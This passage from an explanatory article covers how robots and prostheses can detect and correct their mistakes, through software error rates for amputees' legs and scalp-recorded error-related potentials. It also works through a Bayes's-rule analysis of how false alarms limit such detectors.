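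Recognition software still makes enough errors that corrections are necessary. Ahkami and colleagues recorded muscle signals and movement from five amputees who had short residual limbs and prostheses anchored to the bone. The software misread 5.7% of transitions in tests on recordings, but 11.6% in real time. The average error for individual participants ranged from 1.2% to 23%. At 11.6%, someone who changes between floors, ramps and stairs 50 times a day would experience about six errors. Many might be harmless, especially if the software confused level ground with a gentle ramp. But the participants wore their own unpowered legs, so the predictions didn't affect their walking, and the experiment doesn't show how they would have coped with the errors.

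### Brain responses as a correction signal

People's brains respond automatically to mistakes, and electrodes on the scalp can detect this response, called an error-related potential. The mistake can be the person's own or one made by a machine they are using or watching. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reports that the voltage typically dips about 80 milliseconds after someone makes a wrong choice, followed by a larger rise between 200 and 500 milliseconds. When people learn of a mistake from feedback, the dip comes 200 to 300 milliseconds after the feedback.

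A machine can use the error response to cancel its current action or to learn to act differently, as Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014) explain in *Errare machinale est*. Cancelling works well when it has little downside. In *Online detection of error-related potentials boosts the performance of mental typewriters*, Schmidt, Blankertz and Treder (2012) tested a system that lets people spell using brain signals and cancels a letter when it detects an error response. Detection was 89.1% accurate, and the eleven participants spelled 49% faster on average, with the largest gains among those who had made the most spelling errors.

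Error responses are harder to detect when the robot is moving, because a mistake can occur at any moment and the software has to search continuously. In *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials during the continuous control of a robot*, Lopes-Dias, Sburlea and Müller-Putz (2019) had 15 people steer a robot arm with their right hand. In 30% of trials, they suddenly lost control of the arm and regained it only when the software detected an error response. The true positive rate averaged 70% and the true negative rate 86.8%.

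How useful such a detector is depends on how often the robot makes mistakes. Suppose it catches 70% of wrong movements and gives a false alarm on 13.2% of correct ones. By Bayes's rule, the share of alarms that indicate a real mistake is:

| Movements that are wrong | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 30% | 69% |
| 10% | 37% |
| 5% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% |

If 5% of movements are wrong, a robot that cancelled its action after every alarm would usually cancel a correct one. This problem can be hard to see in experiments because they include so many mistakes. In most of the 13 studies that Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed, the researchers programmed the robot to err in 20% to 35% of trials.

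The robot can instead treat an alarm as evidence. Suppose it puts the probability that the operator wants the left cup at 0.92. With the same detector, an alarm lowers that probability to 0.68, and no alarm raises it to 0.97. At 0.68, the robot could slow down, ask a question or give the operator more control while keeping its guess, which is still probably right.

An alarm also doesn't show what is wrong. If there are two cups, the operator probably wants the other one, but if there are eight, the alarm rules out only one. She may also have reacted to the arm's speed or an unexpected stop, even though the arm was heading for the right cup.

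A system in the review dealt with this by adding hand gestures. A robot chose a target for drilling, and when the software detected a brain response to an error, a human supervisor gestured left or right to correct the choice. The robot ended up at the correct target 97.3% of the time, although detection of the brain response was only about 54% accurate, which is the lowest figure in the review and comes from two people. The gestures therefore probably account for much of the robot's final accuracy.

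Detection was most accurate, at 87.2%, in a study where a robot learned what people's gestures meant. The robot treated an error response to a wrong action as a penalty, and it learned better when detection was more accurate. In another study, a humanoid robot chose one of three objects and people had to guess which from its gaze. Detection was about 82% accurate, and the robot used it to adapt, which raised correct guesses from 33% to between 70% and 90% within 10 to 40 trials. The robot thus learned how to make its choice easier to read, whereas Liu and colleagues' arm calculates how to do so.

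None of the 13 studies involved a prosthetic leg, and timing alone would make that application difficult. The person first has to perceive the error, and the response then takes up to half a second. By then, the amputee in Zhang and colleagues' trial was already off balance. The response might still help a leg learn which modes to avoid on later steps.

All 13 studies also took place in laboratories, often with participants who had no other task. When participants had to do mental arithmetic while controlling an arm, their error responses weakened. Boredom had a similar effect in a long simulated search task. The signal may therefore be least reliable when an operator is overloaded or inattentive, which is also when she is least likely to correct the robot by hand.
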